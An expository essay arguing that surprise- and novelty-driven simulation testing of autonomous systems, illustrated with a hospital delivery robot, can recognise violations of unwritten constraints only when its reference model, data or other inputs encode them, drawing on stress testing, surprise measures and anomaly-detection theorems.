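# Why surprise-driven failure search needs a reference model of normal behaviour

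## What is surprise-driven failure search, and what is it meant to find?

Surprise-driven failure search is a way of testing autonomous systems, such as a car's driving software or a delivery robot, in simulation. A search program runs the system through many situations and steers towards those in which the system does something new or unexpected. Engineers want it to find failures they did not foresee. Some also hope it will reveal rules of good behaviour that nobody thought to write down. The approach draws on older work in the automated search for violations of written requirements and in a branch of evolutionary computing that rewards novelty instead of progress towards a goal.

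In the example of a hospital robot that carries medicines along a corridor, the *system under test* is the robot's control software, whose failures the engineers are looking for. The *simulator* is a program that computes, step by step, what the robot senses, how it moves and what happens around it. The search can vary the *disturbances*, which are outside influences such as a nurse stepping out of a room, a trolley standing in the way or a slightly wrong sensor reading. The *specification* is the written statement of what the system must and must not do, which for this robot is "deliver on time, touch nothing".

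### Searching for a broken requirement

Failures in a mature system are rare, so engineers who test it with random disturbances would wait a long time to see one. *Falsification* is a directed search of a simulator for a run that breaks a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator as a function $f$ that turns a sequence of disturbances $x$ into a sequence of states $f(x)$. Falsification looks for an $x$ such that $f(x)$ violates the specification. The search needs a score that shows how close a run came to a violation, but no knowledge of how the system works inside.

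When engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, they get such a score, called robustness. It is positive while the requirement holds, falls as the run approaches a violation, and turns negative once the run breaks the requirement. For example, Corso and colleagues give a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The score at each moment is the larger of two differences, the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet, and the score for the whole flight is the lowest of these values. Two aircraft whose closest approach is 700 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically score 200. If the closest approach is 400 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically, the differences are −100 and −40,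 so the score is −40 and the search has found a failure. A falsification algorithm alters the disturbances, runs the simulator again, favours alterations that lower the score, and can stop when the score turns negative. For the hospital robot, the score would combine the seconds left before the deadline with the gap between the robot and the nearest object.

The score guides the search, and its sign also determines whether a run counts as a failure. The *test oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define it as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and observed responses, but may give no answer for some sequences. They also define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and remark that for all but the most trivial programs nobody can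 know what it would answer.

Practical oracles come in four kinds, which differ in how they reach a verdict. A *specified* oracle checks behaviour against a formal statement of what the system should do, such as the separation rule for aircraft. A *derived* oracle relies instead on an earlier version of the system, its documentation, records of past runs, or a relation that should hold between several runs. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, used such a relation to test a simulated drone without specifying the correct flight path. They flew it past obstacles from one point to another and then back, and required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction.

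An *implicit* oracle uses knowledge that applies to nearly every program, for example that a crash is a fault. Barr and colleagues point out an exception, which is that a crash is welcome in a system built to find crashes. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person, the *human* oracle, has to look at the run and judge it. Most of the literature is about the other kinds. Of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues classified, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 56 with the lack of an automatic oracle. But people know things about a hospital corridor that no specification contains, so the human oracle matters more here than its share of the literature suggests.

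Language models have since complicated the division. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It keeps most of the older categories and adds a new source of verdicts, the knowledge the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification.

### Adaptive stress testing

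The best example for what follows is adaptive stress testing, a method from the 2010s that combines a written definition of failure with an explicit model of normal behaviour. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely way a system can fail. The objective includes likelihood because a search that ignores it can nearly always produce a collision, for example by making an oncoming driver swerve at the last moment.

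The method starts from a simulator with the system inside it. Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at step $t$, and $x_t$ the disturbance at that step. A *disturbance model* $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability density of each disturbance in each state, so it assigns a high value to a pedestrian who walks straight on and a low one to a pedestrian who suddenly sprints. Somebody also defines a set $E$ of states that count as failures. The task is then

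$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $T$ is the last step of the run. In words: among all runs that end in $E$, find the one whose disturbances are the most probable when multiplied together.

Lee and colleagues solve this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. The program acts as the adversary and chooses the disturbances. At every step before the end, it receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is lower for less likely disturbances. If the run ends in $E$, it receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a user-supplied measure of how close the run came to failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product in the formula, so maximising the total reward also maximises the probability of the path,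 provided that the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart to make the program look for a failure first. Once it has found one, it searches only for a more likely path to failure, regardless of how severe the failure is.

The method can also work on simulators that hide their internal state. There the learner gets three things back after each step: the probability of the disturbance, whether the run has entered $E$, and the miss distance. Lee and colleagues used this form on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing, with near mid-air collisions as $E$. (An extension of the method looks for failures that one system has and another lacks.)

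*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to driving, using a simple example. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at up to 25 miles an hour, and $E$ is the set of states in which it hits a pedestrian. The search controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise enters the car's measurements of them. The disturbance model is a bell curve centred on zero, so a pedestrian on average keeps the same speed and direction. The search found collisions. The driving model ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, so the car could hit a person who moved quickly off the kerb.

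The search in this example depends on knowledge from two outside inputs, $E$ and the disturbance model. Someone has to write $E$. Lee and colleagues note that it can be any event, so the method would search for blocked doorways as readily as for collisions, but only after a person has added blocked doorways to the set. The disturbance model describes what the environment normally does, and engineers build it from expert judgement or data. Koren and colleagues say of their own model that real pedestrians might well behave differently depending on where they are and what they are paying attention to.

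Scenario search in 2026 has far richer material to work with. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that simulates camera and lidar data for scenes as rare as an encounter with a tornado. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a temporal-logic specification of a dangerous situation, an optimiser edits machine-generated traffic until it fits the specification, and a monitor accepts or rejects the result using the same specification. People still write down what counts as bad driving. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), for example, collects 19 driving objectives and scores how badly a run violates each one.

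### The hope

Writing $E$ is laborious, and engineers keep running into problems they had not planned for. In the interviews behind *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), one practitioner recalled that the team had difficulty distinguishing lane lines at sunset on California highways, which their scenario-based tests had not led them to expect. The industry's usual remedy seemed to be more and longer road tests. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint that early formal methods rely heavily on hand-made specifications and become hard to scale as the number of possible interactions grows.

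The objective of adaptive stress testing needs $E$. Without the requirement that the run end in failure, the most probable run is one in which the pedestrian holds course, the sensors work perfectly and nothing of interest happens. A search that drops $E$ therefore needs some other reward to steer it away from ordinary runs.

Evolutionary computing offers two candidates. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, rewards behaviour only for being unlike behaviour already seen. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the example of a maze full of misleading dead ends, where a search that tries to get closer to the goal runs into them, while novelty search explores the maze more efficiently. Surprise search, the subject of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewards behaviour for differing from what was predicted. A search's *reference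 model*, or reference for short, is whatever supplies the expectation that the search compares behaviour against. It may be a probability model, a data set, another system or a person.

Testers have used these ideas with some success. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used a search that rewarded diverse scenarios to test a robot arm that shares control with its user. The search found a case that the researchers called surprising, in which two objects were lined up in a column in front of the robot and it never reached the right one, even though the user steered almost perfectly. *TeraSim* (2025) presents generated traffic as a way to uncover "unknown unsafe events" that fixed sets of scenarios miss. The programme of SEAMS (2026), a conference on self-adaptive software, includes a paper on using novelty search to evolve test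 suites for autonomous vehicles.

In these cases, the engineers already knew that the robot arm should reach the object its user wanted and that a car should see its lane, but they failed to foresee the circumstances in which the system would break these requirements. The larger hope is that the search will also reveal *unwritten constraints*, conditions that people expect the system to respect but that appear nowhere in its specification.

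We can test that hope on the hospital robot. Suppose the simulator divides the corridor floor into 16 cells, and the robot has room to go around any one of them. One cell is directly in front of the emergency exit. The ward staff all expect the robot to keep that cell clear so that patients and staff can get out in a fire, but nobody has written this down. The specification still requires only that the robot deliver on time and touch nothing.

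One night the simulated robot comes up early and waits for the nurse in front of the exit. It delivers on time and touches nothing. Falsification gives the run a score well above zero, and adaptive stress testing, with an $E$ made up of late deliveries and collisions, gives it no bonus. A search for novelty could easily bring the robot to that cell, if only because the robot had never waited there before. The search would then have *produced* a violation, meaning that it ran a scenario in which the robot breaks the constraint. To *recognise* the violation, it would also have to mark that run as a failure. Whether it can do so depends on what its sources *encode*. A source encodes a constraint if a different constraint would have made the source different in a way the search can read.

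Behaviour is novel or surprising only relative to some model of what has happened or what normally happens. A search that uses novelty and surprise may therefore produce a violation of an unwritten constraint, by luck or by thoroughness, but it can detect the violation only if something it has access to already encodes the constraint.

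## Are novelty and surprise properties of an event or of a model?

Novelty and surprise depend on both the event and the model. All standard definitions of surprise use a prediction or a belief, and those of novelty use a store of earlier observations and a way to measure difference. Changing these inputs changes the score, even if the event stays the same.

### One event under two models

A self-driving car stops at a green light. One model of traffic takes in only the colour of the light and gives such a stop a probability of 0.001. *Shannon surprise*, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability $p(y)$ that a model assigns to an observation $y$:

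$$S(y) = -\log_2 p(y).$$

Suppose a model gives a car stopping at a green light a probability of 0.001. The surprise, which is the negative base-two logarithm of that probability, is about 10 bits, the same as for ten heads in a row from a fair coin. A second model also takes sirens into account. Because an ambulance is approaching, it gives the same stop a probability of 0.25, so the surprise is 2 bits. Both models could be perfectly accurate if one car in a thousand stops at a green light overall and one in four stops when an ambulance approaches.

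*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves a belief. An observer gives each of several hypotheses $\theta$ a probability, sees something, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_\theta q(\theta) \log_2 \frac{q(\theta)}{r(\theta)}.$$

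The formula is not symmetric, and papers differ on the order of the two beliefs. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, use the earlier belief as $q$, while Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, use the later one.

Suppose an observer who cannot hear the siren gives a nearby ambulance a probability of 0.002. The car stops with probability 0.25 if there is an ambulance and about 0.0005 if there is none, so the overall probability of a stop is again roughly 0.001. After the stop, the observer's probability of an ambulance rises to about one half. The Bayesian surprise is 3.5 bits if the later belief is the first argument of the divergence and 1.0 bit if the earlier belief is. For an observer who already knew about the ambulance, the Bayesian surprise is zero because the stop doesn't change their belief about it, but the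 Shannon surprise is still 2 bits.

The two measures can differ much more than this. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. Each landing point is improbable, so every throw has a high Shannon surprise, but someone who understands the board learns nothing from a throw. Bayesian surprise avoids this mistake, but beliefs become harder to change as data accumulate. After a million simulated runs, one odd run would hardly change the belief, however much it mattered.

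### Eighteen definitions and their inputs

Shannon and Bayesian surprise are the best known of many surprise measures. Modirshanechi and colleagues collected ten, mostly from neuroscience, where researchers want to know which measure best explains brain signals. Eight of the ten have two versions, depending on how the observer allows for a sudden change in the environment, so there are 18 definitions in all. They write a surprise measure as a function of three arguments: the observation, a cue that helps to predict it (such as the colour of the light), and the observer's belief about the hidden state of the environment. Surprise therefore can't be computed without specifying the observer's belief.

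The definitions use that belief in different ways. Some reduce it to a single predicted value and measure the error, so if the predicted speed was 40 kilometres an hour and the car stands still, the surprise is 40. Others, including Shannon surprise, need the probability of what happened. Bayesian surprise and related measures need the whole distribution over hypotheses, because two beliefs can give an observation the same probability and still change by different amounts in response to it.

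Modirshanechi and colleagues also sort the definitions by what they measure, and here too each family needs something from outside the event.

| Family | What it measures | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How unexpected the observation is | A predicted value, or a probability for the observation |
| Change-point detection surprise | How much better the original belief would have predicted the observation than the current one does | The current belief and an original belief to fall back on |
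| Confidence-corrected surprise | The mismatch, with more weight on it if the observer was confident | The current belief, and a flat or original belief to compare its confidence with |
| Information-gain surprise | How far the observation moves the belief, or the predictions that follow from it | The belief beforehand and a rule for updating it |

Two of these measures can move in opposite directions even when the beliefs are the same. Bayes factor surprise, from the change-point family, divides the probability of the observation under the original belief by its probability under the current one. An observation that fits the original belief well scores high because it suggests that the environment has changed. In the version of Shannon surprise that allows for sudden changes, the same good fit lowers the score because it makes the observation more probable. An engineer who uses surprise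 to guide a search therefore has to choose a formula as well as a model.

### Novelty needs a memory and a measure of difference

An observation is surprising if it differs from what was predicted, and novel if it differs from what is remembered. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* illustrates the difference with a card game from *Searching for Surprise* by Yannakakis and Liapis, the paper that introduced surprise search. A player turns over cards one at a time and tries to predict the next. While every card is new, novelty is at its highest, but surprise is low because the player has come to expect a new card each time. When an earlier card reappears, novelty falls and surprise rises.

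Novelty search, the subject of Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), turns the memory into an algorithm. A *behaviour descriptor* $\varphi$ reduces each run to a few numbers, and an *archive* keeps a selection of the runs that the search has already tried. In every generation the program makes altered copies of its candidates, runs them, and gives each candidate $x$ the score

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(v_i)\big),$$

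where $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the $k$ runs whose descriptors lie closest to that of $x$, out of the archive and the current generation. High scorers become the parents of the next generation. Some candidates also enter the archive: according to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), some implementations add the most novel ones and others pick at random.

For the hospital robot, let the descriptor be the place where the robot waits, in metres from the ward door, and let $k$ be 2. The archive holds waits at 1, 2 and 3 metres. A wait at 2.5 metres scores 0.5. The emergency exit is 9 metres from the door, so a wait in front of it scores 6.5, the average of 6 and 7. A wait against the blank wall opposite the exit also scores 6.5, because it is the same distance from the door. Once the archive contains two waits at the exit, a third scores zero, even though it blocks the exit just as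 much.

The result changes again if the descriptor is the delivery time. Suppose the first wait at the exit led to a delivery after 180 seconds, and the archive contains deliveries after 179, 181 and 186 seconds. The run then scores 1 and does not stand out.

Whoever picks the descriptor therefore decides what can count as new. Researchers have used the final position of a robot in a maze, the centre of mass of a walking robot, and the brightness and symmetry of evolved pictures as descriptors. A search that records only final positions gives no reward for a new route to a position already reached. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes choosing the descriptor as the hardest part of the method, and adds that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the subjectivity of the descriptor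 compromises what novelty search can achieve.

Two methods each replace part of this apparatus with a learned component that serves the same purpose. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, observe that people usually build descriptors from hand-designed features, and propose learning the descriptor instead. But a learned descriptor can only pick up distinctions that matter in the material it learns from. *BR-NS* (2021) removes the archive and keeps the memory of earlier runs in a function trained on past behaviours to imitate a second, fixed function. It feeds each new behaviour to both functions and measures novelty as the gap between their outputs.

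*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of how novelty depends on the model. A theory of novelty consists of a space of world states, a description of what the agent can perceive, functions that measure dissimilarity, thresholds for those functions, and a record of experience. Each set of choices defines a different theory, and any given task has infinitely many possible theories.

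Boult and colleagues use the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Ordinary distance between two versions of this world depends on the choice of units. The hospital robot has the same problem if its descriptor combines position and delivery time. A run that differs from the archive by 6 metres counts as less novel than one that differs by 30 seconds, but if time is recorded in minutes, the second difference becomes 0.5 and the order reverses. For CartPole, Boult and colleagues compare consequences instead of distance. They put both worlds into the same observable state, apply the action that would be best in the first world, and measure how far apart the next observations are. This solves the problem of units but requires an agent that knows the best action. If no optimal agent is available, they suggest using another reference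 agent and accept that the result will depend on which one is used.

Surprise search replaces the archive with a forecast of the search's own next step. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* defines this forecast as $\mathbf{p} = m(h,k)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ denotes the behaviours predicted for the current generation, $m$ the prediction model, $h$ the number of past generations the model uses (at least two, since a trend needs two points), and $k$ how local the prediction is. Each candidate's score is its distance from the predicted behaviours. Suppose the simulated robots waited at 2 metres two generations ago and at 3 metres in the last one, so a straight-line forecast gives 4 metres. A robot that waits at 4 metres scores zero, even though none has waited there before, while one that goes back to 2 metres scores 2.

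This lets the program return to places that novelty search would avoid. In 60 randomly generated mazes, it found the way out more often than novelty search, and faster on average. But its expectation is an odd one for a tester, because it concerns where the search was heading and includes nothing about what hospital staff or even hospital robots normally do.

### A perfect density model does not fix what is anomalous

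How often a robot drives slowly does not depend on the units used, so frequencies seem a more objective basis for judging novelty than distances. Many anomaly detectors therefore estimate the probability density of normal data and flag the points where it is low, but the results have been disappointing. Several groups found, for example, that models trained on one standard set of images failed to flag images from an entirely different set. A common explanation was that the estimated density was not good enough. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the method can fail even when the density is exactly right.

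The reason is that a density is an amount of probability per unit of length, and the length depends on the variable. If $f$ is an invertible function and $z = f(x)$, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Where $f$ stretches the axis, the density falls, and where $f$ compresses it, the density rises.

Let $x$ be the hospital robot's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and suppose its true density is $2x$ between 0 and 1, so the robot mostly drives fast. An engineer who logs speed will find slow driving odd. A colleague logs kinetic energy, which is proportional to speed squared, as $z = x^2$. The density of $z$ is $2x / 2x = 1$ everywhere, so no speed is odder than any other. A third engineer logs $w = x^4$, whose density is $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$. This is highest for the slowest driving, so fast driving is now the odd behaviour.

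| Logged variable | Density at a tenth of top speed | Density at nine tenths of top speed | What looks odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (speed) | 0.2 | 1.8 | Slow driving |
| $z = x^2$ (energy) | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| $w = x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 | Fast driving |

All three logs describe the same trips, and anyone can convert one into another without losing information.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with practically any distribution. The energy variable in the example is the cumulative distribution function of the speed, meaning the probability of driving at that speed or slower. A generalisation of this function flattens any strictly positive density on a convex region, in any number of dimensions. Their first proposition goes further and shows that, for any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, a continuous, invertible change of variables makes the density at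 each point equal to that point's score. In one dimension, the new variable is the integral of $p(x)/s(x)$. With $p(x) = 2x$ and $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$, the integrand is $4x^3$ and the integral is $x^4$, the third engineer's variable.

A second proposition shows that fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example as a standard bell curve, does not rule out such tricks when there are at least two dimensions. For any two points, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so an inlier and an outlier can trade roles. The proof constructs this map by flattening the distribution, rotating a small region so that the points change places, and then undoing the flattening.

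Le Lan and Dinh give a simple example in which an anomaly detector fails even with the true density. Nearly all the pixels in their image are shades of black, and a few are white. The black shades are spread over a large volume of colour space and the white ones over a tiny volume, so their densities are equal. The detector therefore flags only one particular dark grey, whereas a person would pick out the white pixels.

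For continuous quantities, Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of a density, so it also depends on the choice of variables. The disturbance model in adaptive stress testing is a density too, so engineers who describe the same disturbances with different variables may get a different "most likely" failure. The stop at the green light doesn't have this problem, because it is a single event whose probability stays the same under any change of variables. But someone has to decide what counts as one event. The robot drives at less than a tenth of its top speed with probability 0.01, and it drives at between 0.9 and 0.9055 of its top speed with the same probability, although that range is much narrower. Le Lan and Dinh regard such a division into events as explicitly stated prior knowledge.

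### Must the verdict be independent of the variables?

Their argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on a point should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions someone uses, just as a photograph of a cat shows a cat in any file format. According to a commentary from appliedAI TransferLab, a machine-learning group, reviewers for the ICLR conference rejected the paper in 2020 mainly because they did not accept this principle. The commentary agrees with the reviewers.

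It gives the example of physicists who study a new particle. They know that its state is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one interval where the density is half as high, and they want to find that interval. Their instrument can only compare two particles and show which has the higher state, so they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that have a lower state. This fraction is the cumulative distribution function again, and its values are spread evenly wherever the interval is, so no amount of data will help them find it. A method that ignored the choice of variables would have the same problem with every data set, because it would have to produce the same results for the original data and the flattened version.

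The objection is a convincing criticism of the principle. A good choice of variables reflects knowledge about which differences matter, and there is no reason to discard that knowledge. But surprise is still relative to a model. If detectors work because someone chose informative variables, then that choice is part of the reference model, along with the density, and a tester has to check whether both encode the constraint.

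Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring each point by a *likelihood ratio*, $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the density of normal data and $q$ is a second, "background" density. A change of variables divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If $q$ is uniform over all speeds, the ratio for the hospital robot is $2x$ whether the engineers log speed, energy or $x^4$, so slow driving is now the anomaly in all three logs.

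The ranking is stable, but it depends on $q$. If the background is uniform over energy instead of speed, $q(x)$ is $2x$, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the anomaly disappears. An ordinary density score is the special case in which the background is uniform over whichever variable was logged. The ratio makes this assumption explicit and uses two references instead of one.

The second reference is harder to supply, because it amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance at telling a given source of data from an unspecified outlier distribution. According to the TransferLab commentary, people usually assume instead that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data, and do not cluster in one spot. If a robot waits in front of the same exit every night, its anomalies do cluster in one spot, and after enough nights they are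 no longer rare.

Bayesian surprise is a likelihood ratio of sorts, since it compares two beliefs about the same hypotheses, so it too is unaffected by a change of variables. However, it measures only changes in belief about the hypotheses on the list. If none of them concerns exits, a blocked exit can shift the belief only through its effect on something they do cover.

### Could any measure do without a reference?

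The best-known attempt at an absolute measure is algorithmic complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The complexity $K_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer $U$ print $x$. This definition uses no probability model or archive. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$, the complexities differ by at most a constant $c$ that does not depend on the string, so $|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$ for every $x$, because a program of fixed length can translate instructions for one computer into instructions for the other.

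The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but tests of autonomous systems often depend on short facts. Naming one of the 16 cells in the hospital corridor takes 4 bits, and any realistic translation program is far longer than that. One can build a universal computer on which a one-bit program prints "the cell in front of the exit", and another on which a one-bit program prints "the cell by the blank wall". For facts this short, choosing the computer therefore amounts to choosing a reference model.

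It is also unclear whether a short description or a long one should count as surprising. A typical sequence of a thousand coin tosses takes about a thousand bits to describe. A thousand heads in a row take far fewer, yet they look more suspicious. They look suspicious because of the gap between their Shannon surprise under a fair-coin model and the length of their shortest description. The model gives any particular sequence of a thousand tosses a surprise of 1,000 bits, but a program of a few dozen bits or so, on a convenient machine, can print a thousand heads. The surprise depends on the model, however, and if the model is a coin with two heads, the sequence is certain and the gap disappears.

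Algorithmic complexity also cannot be computed in general, so practitioners approximate it with compression software. A compressor gives short codes to the patterns its designers provided for, which is equivalent to assigning those patterns high probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh therefore list a compressor's implicit distribution as a possible background distribution for a likelihood ratio.

More recent proposals try to free surprise from the assumption that the world stays the same. Wang and colleagues study systems that turn inputs $x$ into outputs $y$. They track the *mutual information* between the two, which is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual Information Surprise is the change in its estimate when $m$ new observations join the first $n$:

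$$\mathrm{MIS} = \hat I_{n+m} - \hat I_n.$$

A large rise in the estimated mutual information between inputs and outputs suggests that the new data have revealed more of how outputs depend on inputs. A fall suggests more noise, a changed process, or a search that keeps sampling the same region. The distribution of inputs and outputs may drift without causing surprise, as long as the mutual information stays constant. Wang and colleagues derive a band within which the estimate should remain when it does. For example, after 1,000 observations, ten more should change the estimate by between about −0.05 and +0.07 natural-log units, with 95 per cent confidence. In a simulated pollution-mapping task, a system that reacted to departures from the band predicted more accurately than systems that used the classical measures of surprise.

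This method's baseline is a relationship of constant strength, estimated from the first $n$ observations. The derivation assumes that those observations are representative of the system. The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the data into histogram bins, ten by default. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier measures for depending on a prior belief that is hard to choose well, but their own measure treats the early data as correct. Suppose the hospital robot has waited in front of the emergency exit in every run since the first, whatever the nurse did. Knowing the input then adds no information about where the robot will wait, because it always waits in the same place. The mutual information is zero after both 1,000 and 1,010 runs, so the measure registers no surprise.

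## Can a search find a constraint that none of its inputs encodes?

A search can violate a constraint that none of its inputs encodes, but it can identify the violation only by luck. Its output depends only on its inputs and chance, so if neither has any connection to the constraint, the output has none either. Information theory gives a short proof of this.

### The argument

Let $C$ be the unwritten constraint, for example which cell of the hospital corridor the robot has to keep clear. Let $W$ be everything the engineers give the search: the simulator, the specification, any data, the reference model and the search program. Let $O$ be the output, such as a list of runs with some marked as failures. The program computes $O$ only from $W$ and some random numbers.

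The engineers don't know $C$, so we can treat it as a random quantity. Its *entropy* $H(C)$ is the average Shannon surprise of learning what it is. $H(C \mid O)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has read the output. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(C;O) = H(C) - H(C \mid O).$$

It is zero exactly when $C$ and $O$ are independent, in which case reading the output does not change the odds on any cell. The *data processing inequality* then gives

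$$I(C;O) \le I(C;W).$$

An engineer who has only the output can't know more about the constraint $C$ than a colleague who has both the output and $W$, because the colleague can always ignore $W$. But the output adds nothing to what the colleague can learn from $W$, since he could run the program himself with fresh random numbers and get a result with the same statistical relation to $C$. So the colleague has exactly $I(C;W)$ bits of information about the constraint, and the engineer has at most that. If $I(C;W)$ is zero, the output carries no information about the constraint, whatever the program does and however long it runs.

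The random numbers must be independent of $C$ and $W$ taken together. Suppose $W$ contained the cell's position in encrypted form, and the supposedly random numbers contained the key. A search could then find the cell by combining the two, even though neither reveals it alone. The key is therefore an input and belongs in $W$.

The argument also works without probabilities. Suppose 16 hospitals have the same robot, simulator and specification, and differ only in that the staff of each want a different cell kept clear. Given the same random numbers, the program produces the same output in all 16. If it picks out one cell, it is right in only one hospital.

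### Four missing bits

With 16 equally likely cells, $H(C) = \log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Suppose the simulator represents the corridor as 16 identical squares, with no doors or signs, and nothing else in $W$ depends on where the exit is. Then all 4 bits are missing from $W$.

A search that makes the robot wait in every cell will produce the violation, because in one of the 16 runs the robot waits in front of the exit. If the program marks one run as a failure, it has a 1 in 16 chance of marking the right one. If it marks four, the chance rises to 1 in 4, but each harmless run also has a 1 in 4 chance of being marked. Marking all 16 catches the violation but also raises 15 false alarms.

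The more information $W$ carries about the exit, the better a program can guess its location. If $W$ reveals which half of the corridor contains the exit, it carries 1 bit, and the chance of picking the right cell is 1 in 8. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound on guessing errors, a program that is right nine times out of ten needs at least 3.1 of the 4 bits.

A program with zero information can still be right some of the time, but the inequality rules out doing better than the best blind guess. If half of all hospitals had the exit at the far end of the corridor, a program that always picked the far end would be right half the time, even though its output never varied. Its success would be due to whoever chose the far end when writing it.

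This is why it matters to distinguish producing a violation from recognising it. Broad novelty search is good at producing violations, but it would return the same list of 16 runs if the exit were somewhere else, so whoever reads the list has to recognise the violation. When a nurse points to the run in front of the exit, she supplies the 4 bits.

That can still be useful. The nurse might never have thought to tell anyone that robots shouldn't wait in front of the exit, but she notices as soon as she sees one there. However, she can read 16 runs, not 100,000. If the program shows her only the 100 most novel runs, they will include the violation only by chance unless the novelty measure encodes something about exits.

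### What theorems on outlier detection add

Machine-learning researchers have proved similar limits for *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a detector has examples of normal data and must decide whether a new item comes from a different source. Their theorems also cover cases where some information is available, and show which assumptions make detection possible.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) starts from a very favourable case in which the detector has the exact distribution $P$ of the normal data. The detector computes a score from a single item and flags the item if the score falls in a chosen range. The paper proves that for any such score, as long as different items can share it, there are other distributions $Q$ that the detector can distinguish from $P$ no better than by random guessing.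 The proof constructs $Q$ by moving probability among items with the same score. The scores then have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, so the detector flags the same fraction of items from each.

Suppose the reference for the hospital robot is a record of where robots waited in many hospitals. The exits were in different places, so the recorded waits are spread evenly over the 16 cells. In this hospital, a faulty robot always waits in front of the exit. Each cell has probability 1/16 under the reference, so a detector that scores waits by their probability gives the faulty robot the same score as any other robot.

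The theorem applies to one item at a time. A tester who looked at the whole batch would notice ten waits in a row in the same cell, which would be very improbable under this reference, but ten waits by the blank wall would look just as odd.

*GradPCA* (2025) has a version of the theorem for any fixed yes-or-no detector. To address this, it redefines normal data as the inputs that a given model classifies correctly, and treats anything outside their range as beyond the model's competence. This makes the target clearer, but someone must already be able to tell which classifications are correct.

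Zhang and colleagues also show that if normal and abnormal items overlap, meaning that some items could come from either source, every detector makes some errors. In that case, a wrong model of normal behaviour can beat the right one. If $p$ is the true density of normal items and $q$ that of abnormal ones, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ misdescribes normal behaviour, but ranking items by it gives the best possible detector because it contains $q$. Zhang and colleagues found a practical case in which a half-trained model detected outliers better than the true distribution did, because its errors happened to coincide with the outliers.

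If normal and abnormal items do not overlap, a perfect model gives every abnormal item a density of zero and makes no errors. Zhang and colleagues think this is the case in the well-known failures on images, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles. They therefore attribute those failures to badly estimated models. This is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's result that a perfect density can fail, because a change of variables can rearrange positive densities but cannot make a zero density positive. If acceptable robots never wait in front of the exit, a reference model that captures this exactly encodes the constraint.

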